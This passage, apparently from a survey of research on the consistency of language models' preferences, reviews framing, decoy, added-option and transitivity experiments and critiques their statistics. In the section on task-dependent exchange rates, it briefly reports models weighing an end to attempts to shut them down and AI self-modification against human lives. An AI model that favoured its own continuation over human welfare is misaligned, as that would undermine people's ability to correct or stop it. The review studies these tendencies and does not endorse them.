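Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested pairs of yes-or-no questions that offer the same two courses of action in opposite wordings. To give an invented example, anyone who answers yes to "Should I report my colleague?" should answer no to "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" Most of the models leaned towards "no" with either wording, so their advice reversed when the wording did. The 474 people in that experiment had no such leaning. In an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, GPT-4o was the only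 model without it. The effect had the same direction in almost every model, unlike the effects of order.

Cheung and colleagues also found an omission bias, a tendency to endorse doing nothing over acting. In their first study, they put 22 dilemmas to the models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. In the dilemmas that set the greater good against a moral rule, the models favoured inaction more strongly than the participants did. Such a preference can be consistent, since many people hold, on reflection, that causing harm is worse than allowing it. But the leaning towards "no" makes the omission bias harder to measure, because it adds to the bias when the question is whether to act and works against it when the question is whether to refrain.

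Asking a question both ways, once with inaction as the "no" answer and once as the "yes" answer, separates a leaning towards inaction from the pull of the word "no". Suppose a model recommends inaction 80% of the time when inaction is "no" and 50% when it is "yes". The average, 65%, measures the leaning towards inaction, and half the difference, 15 points, measures the pull of "no". As with order, this arithmetic fails if either pull is strong enough to bring the shares close to 0% or 100%. In a third study, with 491 participants, Cheung and colleagues found both biases again in the models' answers to everyday dilemmas. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the human participants showed neither bias on those dilemmas.

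A much larger experiment changed how a story was told instead of the question at the end. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. Another model then rewrote the posts. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Point-of-view edits retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's vocabulary. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all preserved the core conflict.

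Surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts and point-of-view edits 24.3%. For comparison, the researchers ran the original posts three times and found some disagreement among the three verdicts in 8.3% of cases. They conclude that the surface edits had little effect beyond noise. But three runs have more chances to disagree than a single new run has to depart from the usual verdict. Suppose a post has two plausible verdicts and the less common one comes up with probability p. Three runs then disagree with probability 3p(1 − p), and a further run differs from the majority of the three with probability

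p(1 − p) × (1 + 4p(1 − p))

The second figure is always between a third and two thirds of the first. Applying this to each model gives the last column of the table.

| | Changed by surface edits | Changed by point of view | Disagreement in three runs | Change expected from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% |
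| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% |

The surface edits seem to have had a small but real effect on three of the four models. The verdicts moved about as often in one direction as in the other. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because a deleted sentence can contain relevant information.

Changing the point of view had an effect larger than noise in all four models, shifting blame away from a single party and towards everyone or no one. This may not be an inconsistency. The conflict stays the same, but a careful judge might trust a first-person post, which gives one side's account, differently from a third-person story, which reads like a neutral observer's report.

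van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the story fixed and changed the instructions. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that normally holds a developer's standing instructions, changed 22.5%, ranging from 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 39% for GPT-4.1. When the models received only the post, without any instruction to judge, 55% of verdicts changed, and the share that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. (A further model had to infer these verdicts from free-form advice, a task on which two human annotators agreed only 66% of the time.)

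The paper ranks such changes of procedure above every edit to the stories, but the two sets of rates come from different samples. For the procedural tests, the researchers drew equal numbers of posts from each of the four verdict categories. "Other party at fault", the most stable verdict, made up 55.6% of verdicts in the full collection but only about a quarter in that sample, so the sampling alone would raise the rate of change.

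### Rewordings that add information

Some of the edits in the Reddit experiment were meant to persuade. One had the narrator say that most people they had talked to thought they had overreacted. This is weak evidence, and it raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" should have helped the narrator but raised that share by 1.9 points. In each of the four models, such edits changed between 10.0% and 12.1% of verdicts. A judge with settled standards could also change a verdict after learning what other people thought, so these shifts alone don't show that a model is inconsistent.

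The same holds for the sales messages that Cherep and colleagues placed on product pages, such as "This product is a best seller!" With ratings and prices equal, a message raised a product's chance of being chosen by 55.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 62.1 points for GPT-4o. If two products are otherwise alike, it makes sense to take the best seller. The agents may still give such messages too much weight, but showing that would require measuring how informative the messages are.

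In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between a standard and a premium version of a product after reading a sentence about the shopper. The sentence presented the purchase as either hedonic (for enjoyment) or functional (to get a job done). All 12 models chose the premium version more often after a hedonic sentence than after a functional one, and the average model was more than twice as likely to choose it. The functional sentences accounted for most of the difference, since the models chose the premium version almost as often after a neutral sentence as after a hedonic one.

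The five pairs of sentences differ in how much they reveal about what the shopper wants. Calling a purchase a small treat gives a reason to buy the better version, and that sentence raised the premium share by 248% relative to its functional counterpart. Paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account reveals almost nothing, since the shopper keeps any unspent balance either way. This pair comes closest to describing the same situation in different words, and it had the smallest effect, though the increase was still a sizeable 36%.

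If the hedonic sentences worked by signalling that the shopper cared about quality, they should also have made the models less sensitive to price and more sensitive to differences in quality. Sun and colleagues tested this in the ten models whose logits they could read, by raising the premium price in small steps and, separately, varying the quality of the description. Only 26% of the combinations of model and sentence pair showed both changes, and 12% showed the opposite of both. The sentences therefore shifted all the models towards the same products without changing their trade-offs consistently. The effect was strongest when a model had been nearly indifferent under the neutral sentence. The ceiling at 100% does not explain this, because the researchers measured the effect on the log-odds scale.

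The eight scenario descriptions in the money experiment also mix instructions with redescriptions. Some present the decision-maker as an individual, the head of a household or a committee, while one stresses long-term thinking. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that the share of long-term choices varied across the descriptions by more than 20 percentage points for some models and hardly at all for others, and that the direction of the effect could differ between model families. A model that makes more long-term choices when the prompt stresses the long term is following the prompt. It is less clear why its choices should differ between a committee and an individual with the same deadline.

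### General principles and particular cases

Changes of fact are a larger problem when researchers compare a model's principles with its choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 general questions and used ten paraphrases to estimate the share of answers favouring each principle. They then posed concrete cases in which each option stood for one of the principles. The share favouring a principle differed between the general questions and the concrete cases by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions.

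In one case, GPT-4.1 agreed that it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and chose to swerve a car into one person to spare five. It declined to swerve into two people to spare five. Gu and colleagues count this refusal as a deviation from the stated principle, but the model had agreed only to sacrificing one life for five. A single rule that required saving at least three or four people for each person killed would produce all three answers.

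In another case, only the names and genders in the prompt changed. Speaking as "Peter", GPT-4.1 preferred a very attractive partner earning $70,000 to an average-looking one earning $90,000. Speaking as "Kate", it chose the higher earner. Its explanation of Kate's choice cited compatibility and did not mention gender. This is good evidence of a stereotype but weaker evidence that the model's own preferences conflict, because the prompt asked it to answer for two different people.

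Noise also inflates these average gaps because they are averages of absolute differences. If a model favoured a principle 50% of the time in both settings, and the researchers estimated each share from ten independent answers, the expected measured gap would be about 18 points. The size of the gaps also showed no common pattern. GPT-4.1 departed further from its general answers than Gemini 2.0 Flash did on questions of risk (47 points against 26), but less far in moral dilemmas (24 against 42).

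### Exchange rates that move with the task

People usually use a model for a task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the task changes how a model chooses between the same options. Five models compared 50 outcomes in pairs, including deaths averted in different world regions, sums of money, animals saved and an end to attempts to shut the model down. They chose either with no task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason in the style of the task before they chose, and each pair appeared ten times in each order.

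The researchers fitted a utility score to every outcome, with "no change" fixed at zero. The ratio of two scores is an exchange rate. For example, if averting a death scores 3 in one region and 1.5 in another, the model treats one death averted in the first region as worth two in the second. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five exchange rates was 2.47 times the lowest. Across models, this median ranged from 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When money was compared with a human life, the highest rate was about 1.9 times the lowest.

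Even if the task had no effect, noise would make the highest of five estimates exceed the lowest. If noise gave the logarithm of each exchange rate a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest would typically be about 1.6 times the lowest. Ratios also become unstable when the score in the denominator is close to zero, which probably explains part of the more extreme results. The rankings are firmer evidence. Overall they barely changed between tasks (the average correlation was 0.96), but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. During a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above averting one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions during a video script and for none in the other three conditions.

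A second experiment compared the effect of changing the task with that of paraphrasing the question. The models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. For Llama-3.3-70B, choices differed significantly in 37% of the comparisons between two tasks. Paraphrasing the question produced a significant difference in 10% of comparisons, and changing the temperature did so in 5%, the rate expected by chance.

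The task may be a relevant reason to answer differently, since readers of a school essay and viewers of a video blog expect different things. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate changes in the model's preferences from changes in its guess about what the user wants. Either change would be reasonable for "better vibes". But life expectancy and democracy do not depend on who is reading, and choices on these two traits still differed significantly in 31% of comparisons, compared with 40% for the four subjective traits.

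Part of the effect was predictable. On the country rankings, all five models shifted from their own averages towards the Global South, roughly the poorer countries, while working on the video script, and towards the richer Global North when they had no task. The averages differed between models. On subjective traits, the Mistral, Qwen and Claude models leaned towards the Global South overall. The no-task condition was close to the northern end of each model's range, although earlier studies had treated it as neutral.

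Yazan found fewer shifts when reframing a choice between two qualities for a future update. The baseline question was which quality "you" should choose for an update to "you", with no downside. Three variants made the other quality worse, gave the update to another AI assistant, or asked what the developers should choose. Of 384 comparisons (32 qualities, four models and three variants), 26 showed a significant change, 16 of them when the update was for another assistant. Claude Sonnet 5 chose pride in 37.1% of match-ups for another assistant and 17.7% for itself, and Gemma4-31B chose satisfaction with what it is in 41.9% and 8.1% respectively. Three models chose a self-knowledge quality less often for another assistant: the ability to explain what it is really like for Gemma4-31B and GPT-5.6-Terra, and awareness of its internal state for Qwen3.8-27B.

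Each of the three variants changes who benefits, who decides or what must be given up, so none is a pure rewording. A model can consistently choose one thing for itself and another for a different assistant. The small number of changes is also weak evidence of stability, because each score comes from only 31 match-ups and the significant changes that Yazan quotes are all larger than 11 points. A habit of picking the same slot makes smaller changes even harder to detect. If Claude Sonnet 5 picks the same slot before and after a reframing, the pair counts as a tie both times, even if the reframing has changed how strongly the model favours one of the qualities.

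## Does adding an irrelevant option change the choice?

Suppose a hospital is hiring a nurse. Candidate A has three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, while candidate B has six years of decision-making and three of patient care. Candidate C then applies, with two years of decision-making and five of patient care. C is worse than A on both counts, so a recruiter who can hire A has no reason to hire C. If adding C raises A's share of the choices, C is called a decoy and the increase is called an attraction effect.

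If the added candidate instead had one year of decision-making experience and eight years of patient care, A would become the middle option, and a rise in A's share would be a compromise effect. An added candidate who is about as good as A and has nearly the same experience should take most of their share from A, which is a similarity effect. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because the odds of A against B fall, but it doesn't violate regularity, because neither A's share nor B's rises. Attraction and compromise effects can violate both.

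### Decoys and compromises

The three nurses come from *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024), an early decoy experiment on language models. It had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as recruiters for six jobs and averaged the results over every order of the candidates. The decoy raised the share of the candidate it resembled for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five with GPT-4. GPT-4 also showed the effect for the sixth job, mechanical engineer, once the decoy had the same degree as the candidate it resembled.

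The researchers then tried decoys with every combination of qualifications. A decoy worse than A tended to raise A's share, one worse than B tended to raise B's, and one worse than both had little effect. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect, and GPT-3.5 showed weaker signs of one. A warning that explained the attraction effect, with an example and advice on avoiding it, did not reduce the effect on average. With GPT-3.5, the decoy worked only if it had the same gender as the candidate it resembled.

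Both models are several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest. Decoys also shift choices in people and some animals, and the hiring prompts closely follow the classic human experiments. The models may therefore be repeating results described in their training data, which would have little to do with preference.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested for the attraction and compromise effects with new material. Each "digital twin" was a copy of GPT-4.1 that was given one real person's answers to more than 500 questions and asked to answer as that person would. The twins reproduced neither effect. Famous experiments gave different results. For example, the twins showed a strong default effect (a tendency to stay with a preselected option) in a classic design but none in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the classic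 findings had leaked into the training data.

The missing decoy effects don't show that GPT-4.1 is immune to decoys. A twin predicts somebody else's choice, and a model could do that without the habits it shows when choosing for itself. The twins' answers also varied less than the participants' in 154 of the project's 164 outcomes. If nearly all twins picked the same option without a decoy, adding one could barely have raised that option's share.

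### Duplicates

An added option can also be a copy of an existing one, like the second limerick task described earlier. Luce's rule gives every option a fixed strength and a share of the choices proportional to that strength, so the copy takes some of its share from proofreading. In Amos Tversky's elimination by aspects, published in 1972, the chooser picks one feature at a time and discards every option that lacks it. The two limericks have the same features, so the chooser keeps or discards them together, and they split the original limerick's share.

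Rajput and colleagues tested both theories on Jev, the commercial text classifier mentioned earlier. Given a bank customer's message, for example, Jev returns a probability for each label in a list. Before measuring anything, the researchers registered five hypotheses with a decision rule for each, and froze the texts, the added labels and the analysis code. The study took 299,463 calls. For each text, they compared the correct label with the wrong label that Jev found most plausible. They measured shifts on the texts where both labels had received at least 5% in a preliminary run, which was about a quarter of them. The table shows what happened in the two main datasets when they added a paraphrase of the wrong label.

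| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65.6% | 34.4% | – |
| After, by Luce's rule | 49% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| After, by elimination by aspects | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| After, observed | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

The correct label kept nearly all of its share, as elimination by aspects predicts. But the paraphrase received only about a third of the two wrong labels' combined share, instead of the predicted half. Neither theory fits this result, and the preregistered verdict was "intermediate".

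The researchers also added four labels that were not paraphrases. The next table gives the typical size of each shift in the log-odds, with noise subtracted as described earlier, and the average shift. A positive average favours the correct label. Noise in these comparisons was 0.15 to 0.17 nats.

| Added label | Typical size (nats) | Average shift (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated topic | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 |
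| Random, from the same set | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 |

Every type of added label shifted the odds by more than noise could explain, but only the paraphrase shifted them in a mostly predictable direction. The share of the shift common to all texts (the square of the average shift, divided by the mean squared shift) was more than half for the paraphrase, about an eighth for a label similar to the wrong one, and about a twentieth for an unrelated topic. The direction of the rest depended on the text.

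Adding a label that resembled the wrong answer took probability from that answer, which is a similarity effect. An attraction effect would have raised the answer's probability. The experiment did not test attraction directly, because the added label was not clearly worse than the one it resembled, the way candidate C is clearly worse than A. Rajput and colleagues leave tests of clearly worse decoys to future work.

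The added label's position also mattered. A label similar to the wrong answer shifted the odds by an average of 0.18 nats when it came first in the list and 0.10 when it came last. The paraphrase shifted them by 0.57 and 0.36, respectively.

### Longer lists

One extra label rarely changed Jev's answer. In the banking messages, the most probable label changed in 5% to 6% of cases when the researchers added a label that was not a paraphrase, compared with 1% when they repeated the request. Long lists had a larger effect. As the researchers padded the list with unrelated labels, the typical shift grew from 0.26 nats with four options to 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255. A shift of one nat can turn a probability of 70% into 46% or 86%. With 255 options, the average shift was 0.31 nats against the correct label, and accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4%. Padding with related labels did less damage.

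Rajput and colleagues stopped the shifts by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label. Adding labels then moved the scores by no more than 0.02 nats. But the highest-scoring label was correct less often than Jev's ordinary answer, by 8.7 percentage points overall and by about 16 with 128 options. Jev seems to find the right label by comparing it with the others, so removing the influence of the list also removes useful information.

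Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, repeated the test on the released version of Laya, a small open classifier, and on a version they had trained further. They kept one correct and one wrong label fixed and added other labels one at a time. Each time the list doubled in length, the gap between the two labels' scores grew by 0.24 to 2.07 nats in favour of the correct label. The largest shifts came from the retrained version, which divides its scores by five before turning them into probabilities, so these shifts are 0.16 to 0.41 nats per doubling in the probabilities it returns.

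Khan and colleagues also asked Laya to compare the correct label with each of its rivals separately. The share of texts for which the correct label won every comparison was within 4.7 percentage points of Laya's accuracy on the full list, but the probabilities implied by the comparisons differed from the actual ones by 9 to 23 points on average. In 22% to 38% of Laya's errors on the full list, the correct label had beaten every rival in the separate comparisons.

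Jev and Laya answer questions that have right answers, so these results bear on preferences only by analogy. For a classifier, an extra label can be informative. Adding "stolen card" to a list, for example, probably means that "lost card" covers fewer messages, so a careful reader would adjust the odds between "lost card" and "forgotten PIN". It is harder to see how a model could learn anything about two tasks from the addition of a third that nobody wants.

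### Steady rankings, unsteady strength

Buchanan and Foster did test preferences. Twelve models chose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. The researchers then added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the others. To score the result, they used an index based on D, the change in the log-odds between the original two:

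index = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

The index is 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they change by a factor of three. The models' averages ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. By contrast, when the same models compared portfolios in pairs, their choices were almost always consistent with a ranking, and the proportion of consistent chains ranged from 0.857 to 1. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not.

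However, the ranking test is less demanding than the odds index. It depends only on which portfolio is ahead, so a model whose odds fell from 50 to 5 would still pass. The odds index counts every change in the odds, even when the choice hardly changes.

The index also depends on how sharply a model distinguishes between portfolios in general. Buchanan and Foster estimated how much an extra percentage point of expected return adds to each model's log-odds. Dividing the shift by this figure expresses the effect of the third portfolio in points of return. (The conversions below are rough, because they treat the average index as if every set of portfolios had produced the same shift.)

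| | Index | Change in odds | Equivalent in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.920 | × 1.2 | 4.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | × 1.5 | 0.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.503 | × 3.0 | 3.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | × 5.6 | 4.5 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.122 | × 15 | 1.8 points |

Llama-3.1-8B has the best index of the twelve models, yet the third portfolio shifted its choices by as much as four extra points of return would. That is a large shift, since returns in the experiment ranged from 2% to 18%. The model's odds barely moved because they respond little to anything. Gemma-4-31B has the worst index, but the third portfolio's effect on it, measured in return, was less than half as large. Buchanan and Foster expect reversals only when a model is nearly indifferent, but some of these models would have to count as nearly indifferent even when they favor one portfolio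 by the equivalent of several points of return.

Sampling noise accounts for part of the lower scores among the closed models. The researchers had to sample answers from Claude and GPT-4o, and a change in either direction counts as a breach in the index. With 50 answers per prompt, two prompts that both had even odds would score only about 0.84 on average. The seven open-weight models had no sampling noise, and their scores still covered the whole range from 0.122 to 0.920.

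Buchanan and Foster suspect that the shifts are related to position bias, since some of the models with the strongest bias also had the lowest index. The evidence is weak, because the correlation between the bias score and the index is only about 0.24 across all twelve models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, had the maximum bias score when choosing between two identical portfolios, but its odds were among the steadiest when the researchers added a third portfolio.

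Models that judge other models' answers also sometimes reverse their ranking of two answers when a third one changes. In an appendix to *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had two Llama 3 models rank three answers to the same request, then replaced one of the answers and had the models rank them again. When the replaced answer was first in the list, the other two switched order in 13.5% of cases for the larger model and 17.0% for the smaller. When it was last, they switched in 7.1% and 10.5% of cases. Tripathi and colleagues don't report repeating identical lists, so some of these reversals may be noise of the kind found in *The Coin Flip Judge?*.

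### How careless answers and position can mimic a violation

The odds of choosing A over B can shift even if a model's preferences stay the same. Suppose the model picks at random in 30% of calls, and in the other 70% it chooses A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. The list then gains a third option that the model never prefers.

| | A | B | C | Odds, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 56 + 15 = 71% | 14 + 15 = 29% | – | 2.45 |
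| Three options | 56 + 10 = 66% | 14 + 10 = 24% | 10% | 2.75 |

The considered choices still split 56 to 14, but the random ones now divide three ways instead of two. A and B each lose five percentage points, which is a larger fraction of B's share, so the odds of A over B rise from 2.45 to 2.75. This violates IIA, and making more calls would not remove the shift. Regularity still holds because neither A nor B has gained share.

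This shift is 0.12 nats, slightly more than the average effect of a label similar to the wrong answer in Jev. But random answers cannot explain Jev's shifts, because the unrelated labels received at most 0.1% of the probability on average. If random answers were divided equally among three labels, they could make up no more than 0.3% of the total. Even if the wrong answer had only 5% of the probability, that many random answers would move the log-odds by about 0.01 nats, whereas Rajput and colleagues observed shifts of 0.20 or more. The share of an option that nobody should want is therefore worth reporting, because it puts an upper limit on random answers.

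Careless answers can violate regularity only if they become more common when an option is added. For example, a model might choose carefully between two options and never pick one of them. If it then picked at random in 30% of calls when it had three options, the share of calls in which it picked the previously rejected option would rise from 0% to 10%.

A position habit can also produce a false breach of regularity, even when the researcher randomises the order. In the earlier example of counterbalancing, a model's log-odds favoured proofreading by 1, and first place was worth 3. Proofreading therefore won 98% of the time when it came first and 12% when it came second, an average of 55%. Now add a task that the model never chooses, and shuffle all three. In a third of the prompts, the useless task takes first place and neither of the others gets the bonus, so proofreading wins 73% of the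 time. Its overall share is

(98% + 12% + 73%) / 3 = 61%

Proofreading has gained six points because an unwanted task was added, although the model's preference between the two original tasks has not changed. Rajput and colleagues avoided this in their main comparisons by always putting the added task last and comparing prompts that listed the original two in the same order.

### Eighteen watches

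Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, ran a much larger test on two recent models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models chose from menus made up from 18 Apple Watches. The test used every possible pair and trio, plus 3% of the menus of each larger size, for a total of 8,807 menus. Each model received every menu 2,000 times, with the watches in random order, and made about 17.6 million choices in total.

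The researchers asked whether any random utility model could produce the results. In such a model, each choice follows a ranking of all 18 watches, drawn at random from a mixture that is the same for every menu. The model implies regularity but not constant odds, and it further restricts how choice shares can differ between menus. It allows for duplicates, since the mixture can contain rankings that put two similar watches next to each other. It also allows for random answers at a constant rate, because picking at random is equivalent to drawing every ranking equally often.

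Checking the condition is difficult because 18 watches have 18! possible rankings, more than six quadrillion. Chang and colleagues' main contribution is a faster method for finding the random utility model closest to the data. It took about two minutes per AI model, while existing methods had not finished after 24 hours. The distance between the data and the closest random utility model was 13.4 for GPT-6 Luna (95% CI 11.9 to 14.8) and 7.2 for DeepSeek V4 Flash (95% CI 5.5 to 9.0). Sampling noise is not a plausible explanation for either distance (p = 0.000 for both).

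These distances show that DeepSeek V4 Flash came closer to a fixed mixture of rankings, but they don't show which watches caused the violations or whether an attraction effect was involved. The results also pool all the orders of each menu, so a position habit could have contributed to both rejections, just as it raised the share of proofreading. Analysing the orders separately would show how much of the distance remains.

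A change in the odds is the weakest evidence of an unstable preference, because similar options and careless answers can both cause it. A rise in an option's share is stronger evidence if the rate of careless answers and the effect of position have stayed the same. The evidence is stronger still if the gain moves from A to B when the decoy changes from resembling A to resembling B, since carelessness and position habits would not favour whichever option the decoy resembles. Of these experiments, only the hiring study found such a switch, in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

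## Do a model's preferences form cycles?

A model's preferences form a cycle if, for example, it picks proofreading over writing a limerick, writing a limerick over sorting, and sorting over proofreading. Such cycles seem to be rare in the more capable models, but a model without cycles can still have preferences that don't fit on a single scale of value.

### Weak and strong transitivity

A model's choices vary between calls, so transitivity has to be defined in terms of how often the model picks each option. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) defines three versions. Suppose a model picks A over B and B over C, each at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least half the time too. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires the share for A over C to exceed the smaller of the other two shares, unless all three are equal. Strong stochastic transitivity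 requires the share for A over C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two.

| Proofread over limerick | Limerick over sort | Proofread over sort | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 90% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 80% | 70% | 75% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 80% | 70% | 60% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 80% | 70% | 40% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Only the last row contains a cycle.

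The strong version follows if every option has a value on a single scale, plus independent noise of the same kind. If proofreading scores above the limerick and the limerick above sorting, the gap between proofreading and sorting is the largest of the three, and a larger gap makes the choice more reliable. The logit model, called the Bradley-Terry model when applied to pairwise choices, also gives an exact figure. The odds in the first two columns are 4 and 2.33, which multiply to 9.3, so proofreading should beat sorting 90% of the time.

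A model can have a clear ranking and still fail strong transitivity, because some pairs are easier to compare than others. Suppose a model that likes short letters chooses between a ten-line letter, an eleven-line letter and a limerick. It might pick the ten-line letter over the eleven-line one 95% of the time, because the two differ only in length. It might pick the eleven-line letter over the limerick 55% of the time, and the ten-line letter over the limerick 57% of the time. Strong transitivity would require at least 95% for this last choice.

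Weak transitivity is hardest to test when a choice is close to 50–50, because a small error can then turn a ranking into a cycle. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) notes that existing tests typically take transitivity as the null hypothesis and that the theory behind them assumes no pair has a choice probability of exactly one half. When a model passes such a test, the researcher has found no clear violation but has not shown that the model is transitive.

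### Evidence for a single ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers then fitted a random utility model in which each outcome x has an average value μ_x and its own amount of noise, σ_x:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

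Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap measured in standard deviations into a probability. In randomly sampled triples of outcomes, the probability of a cycle fell steeply as models became more capable (measured by their scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test), and it was below 1% in the largest models.

The fitted values also predicted choices left out of the fit. In the later conference version, Mazeika and colleagues report that the values predicted GPT-4o's preferred outcome in 92.0% of these pairs, compared with 50.3% for simulated coin flips. GPT-4o's values also correlated strongly across seven languages and across different labels and question phrasings.

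This is good evidence that the models' choices roughly follow a ranking. It is weaker evidence that the ranking becomes more consistent as models improve, because the more capable models were also more decisive, and decisiveness alone reduces cycles in sampled choices. If three options fit the logit model perfectly and each beats the next one down 60% of the time, sampling one answer per pair will produce a cycle 22% of the time. At 95%, that falls to 0.5%, although the ranking is the same. The 92% figure has a similar limitation. It counts only which outcome the model chose more often, so a model could score 100% and still fail strong transitivity in many triples.

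Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, found more cycles, but still fewer than chance would produce. Eight models each made 20,000 choices between pairs drawn from 200 films. Between 3.8% and 12.7% of triples formed a cycle, depending on the model, compared with 25% for coin flips. Choices simulated from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to each model's answers formed cycles in 16.1% to 19.9% of triples. Jee and Shaw conclude that the real choices were more coherent than the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

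That second comparison is weaker evidence of a consistent ranking than it seems, because the simulation adds noise to every choice, whereas the real models ran at temperature zero and gave the same answer in at least 95.9% of repeats on average. With so little noise, the models could easily produce fewer cycles than the simulation even if they followed a ranking only loosely. So little noise also can't explain many of the cycles that did occur. Some may come from a tendency to choose by position, since the films appeared in random order. The procedure also concentrated on closely matched films, where cycles are more likely.

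*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025), an earlier benchmark, seems to give an even better result. The researchers gave ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models five sets of gambles from experiments on people. Each gamble offered a prize and a chance of winning it, and the researchers presented the pairs in six formats. For each of the 300 combinations of model, gamble set and format, they separately compared weak transitivity and a mixture of rankings with a statistical model that allows any choice probabilities. They found substantial evidence against weak transitivity in one case and against a mixture in ten. All 11 failures came from models fine-tuned for chat or instructions, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred in the format that combined percentages with dollar signs.

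However, a model with no preferences would also do well on this benchmark. If it picked at random, or always picked the first gamble, its pooled answers would be close to 50–50 for every pair, which a mixture of rankings fits easily. With five gambles, only about 5% of all possible sets of choice probabilities fit a mixture, so the statistical method strongly favours the mixture when the data fit it. By a rough calculation, random answers would favour the mixture by nearly 20 to 1 and give no clear evidence for or against weak transitivity. Song and colleagues found that the mixture was consistently the best account of the base models, the versions without fine-tuning. Those models may have drawn on several rankings, or they may have hardly distinguished between the gambles.

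### Testing the single scale

Chawla and colleagues tested strong transitivity directly in seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. In four tasks of 50 items each, the models chose which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, which of two US cities has more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The sacrifice dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on people. Every pair appeared in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels, and the models answered each version repeatedly.

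To score the answers, the researchers first ranked the items by their average share of wins against all other items, known as the Borda count. For each triple in that order, they computed the shortfall from strong transitivity:

shortfall = max(max(P(A over B), P(B over C)) − P(A over C), 0)

The shortfall is 20 percentage points when the shares are 80%, 70% and 60%, as in the third row of the first table. The test statistic is the average shortfall over all triples.

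Sampling noise would produce some shortfalls even if a model had a perfect scale. To estimate their average size, the researchers fitted a curve that gives the probability of winning as a function of the difference between two items' Borda counts, requiring only that it never fall and that it equal 50% at zero. They then used the curve to simulate 1,000 sets of answers, each with as many comparisons as the real data, and computed the average shortfall in each set. The real average shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every combination of model and task.

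Some of the violations were cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Differences between prompts could have caused these results, so the researchers repeated the test for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The excess shortfall was positive and significant in all eight. The second column of the table gives the typical excess over the simulations, from the least to the most affected model. The third column concerns the mixture model described below.

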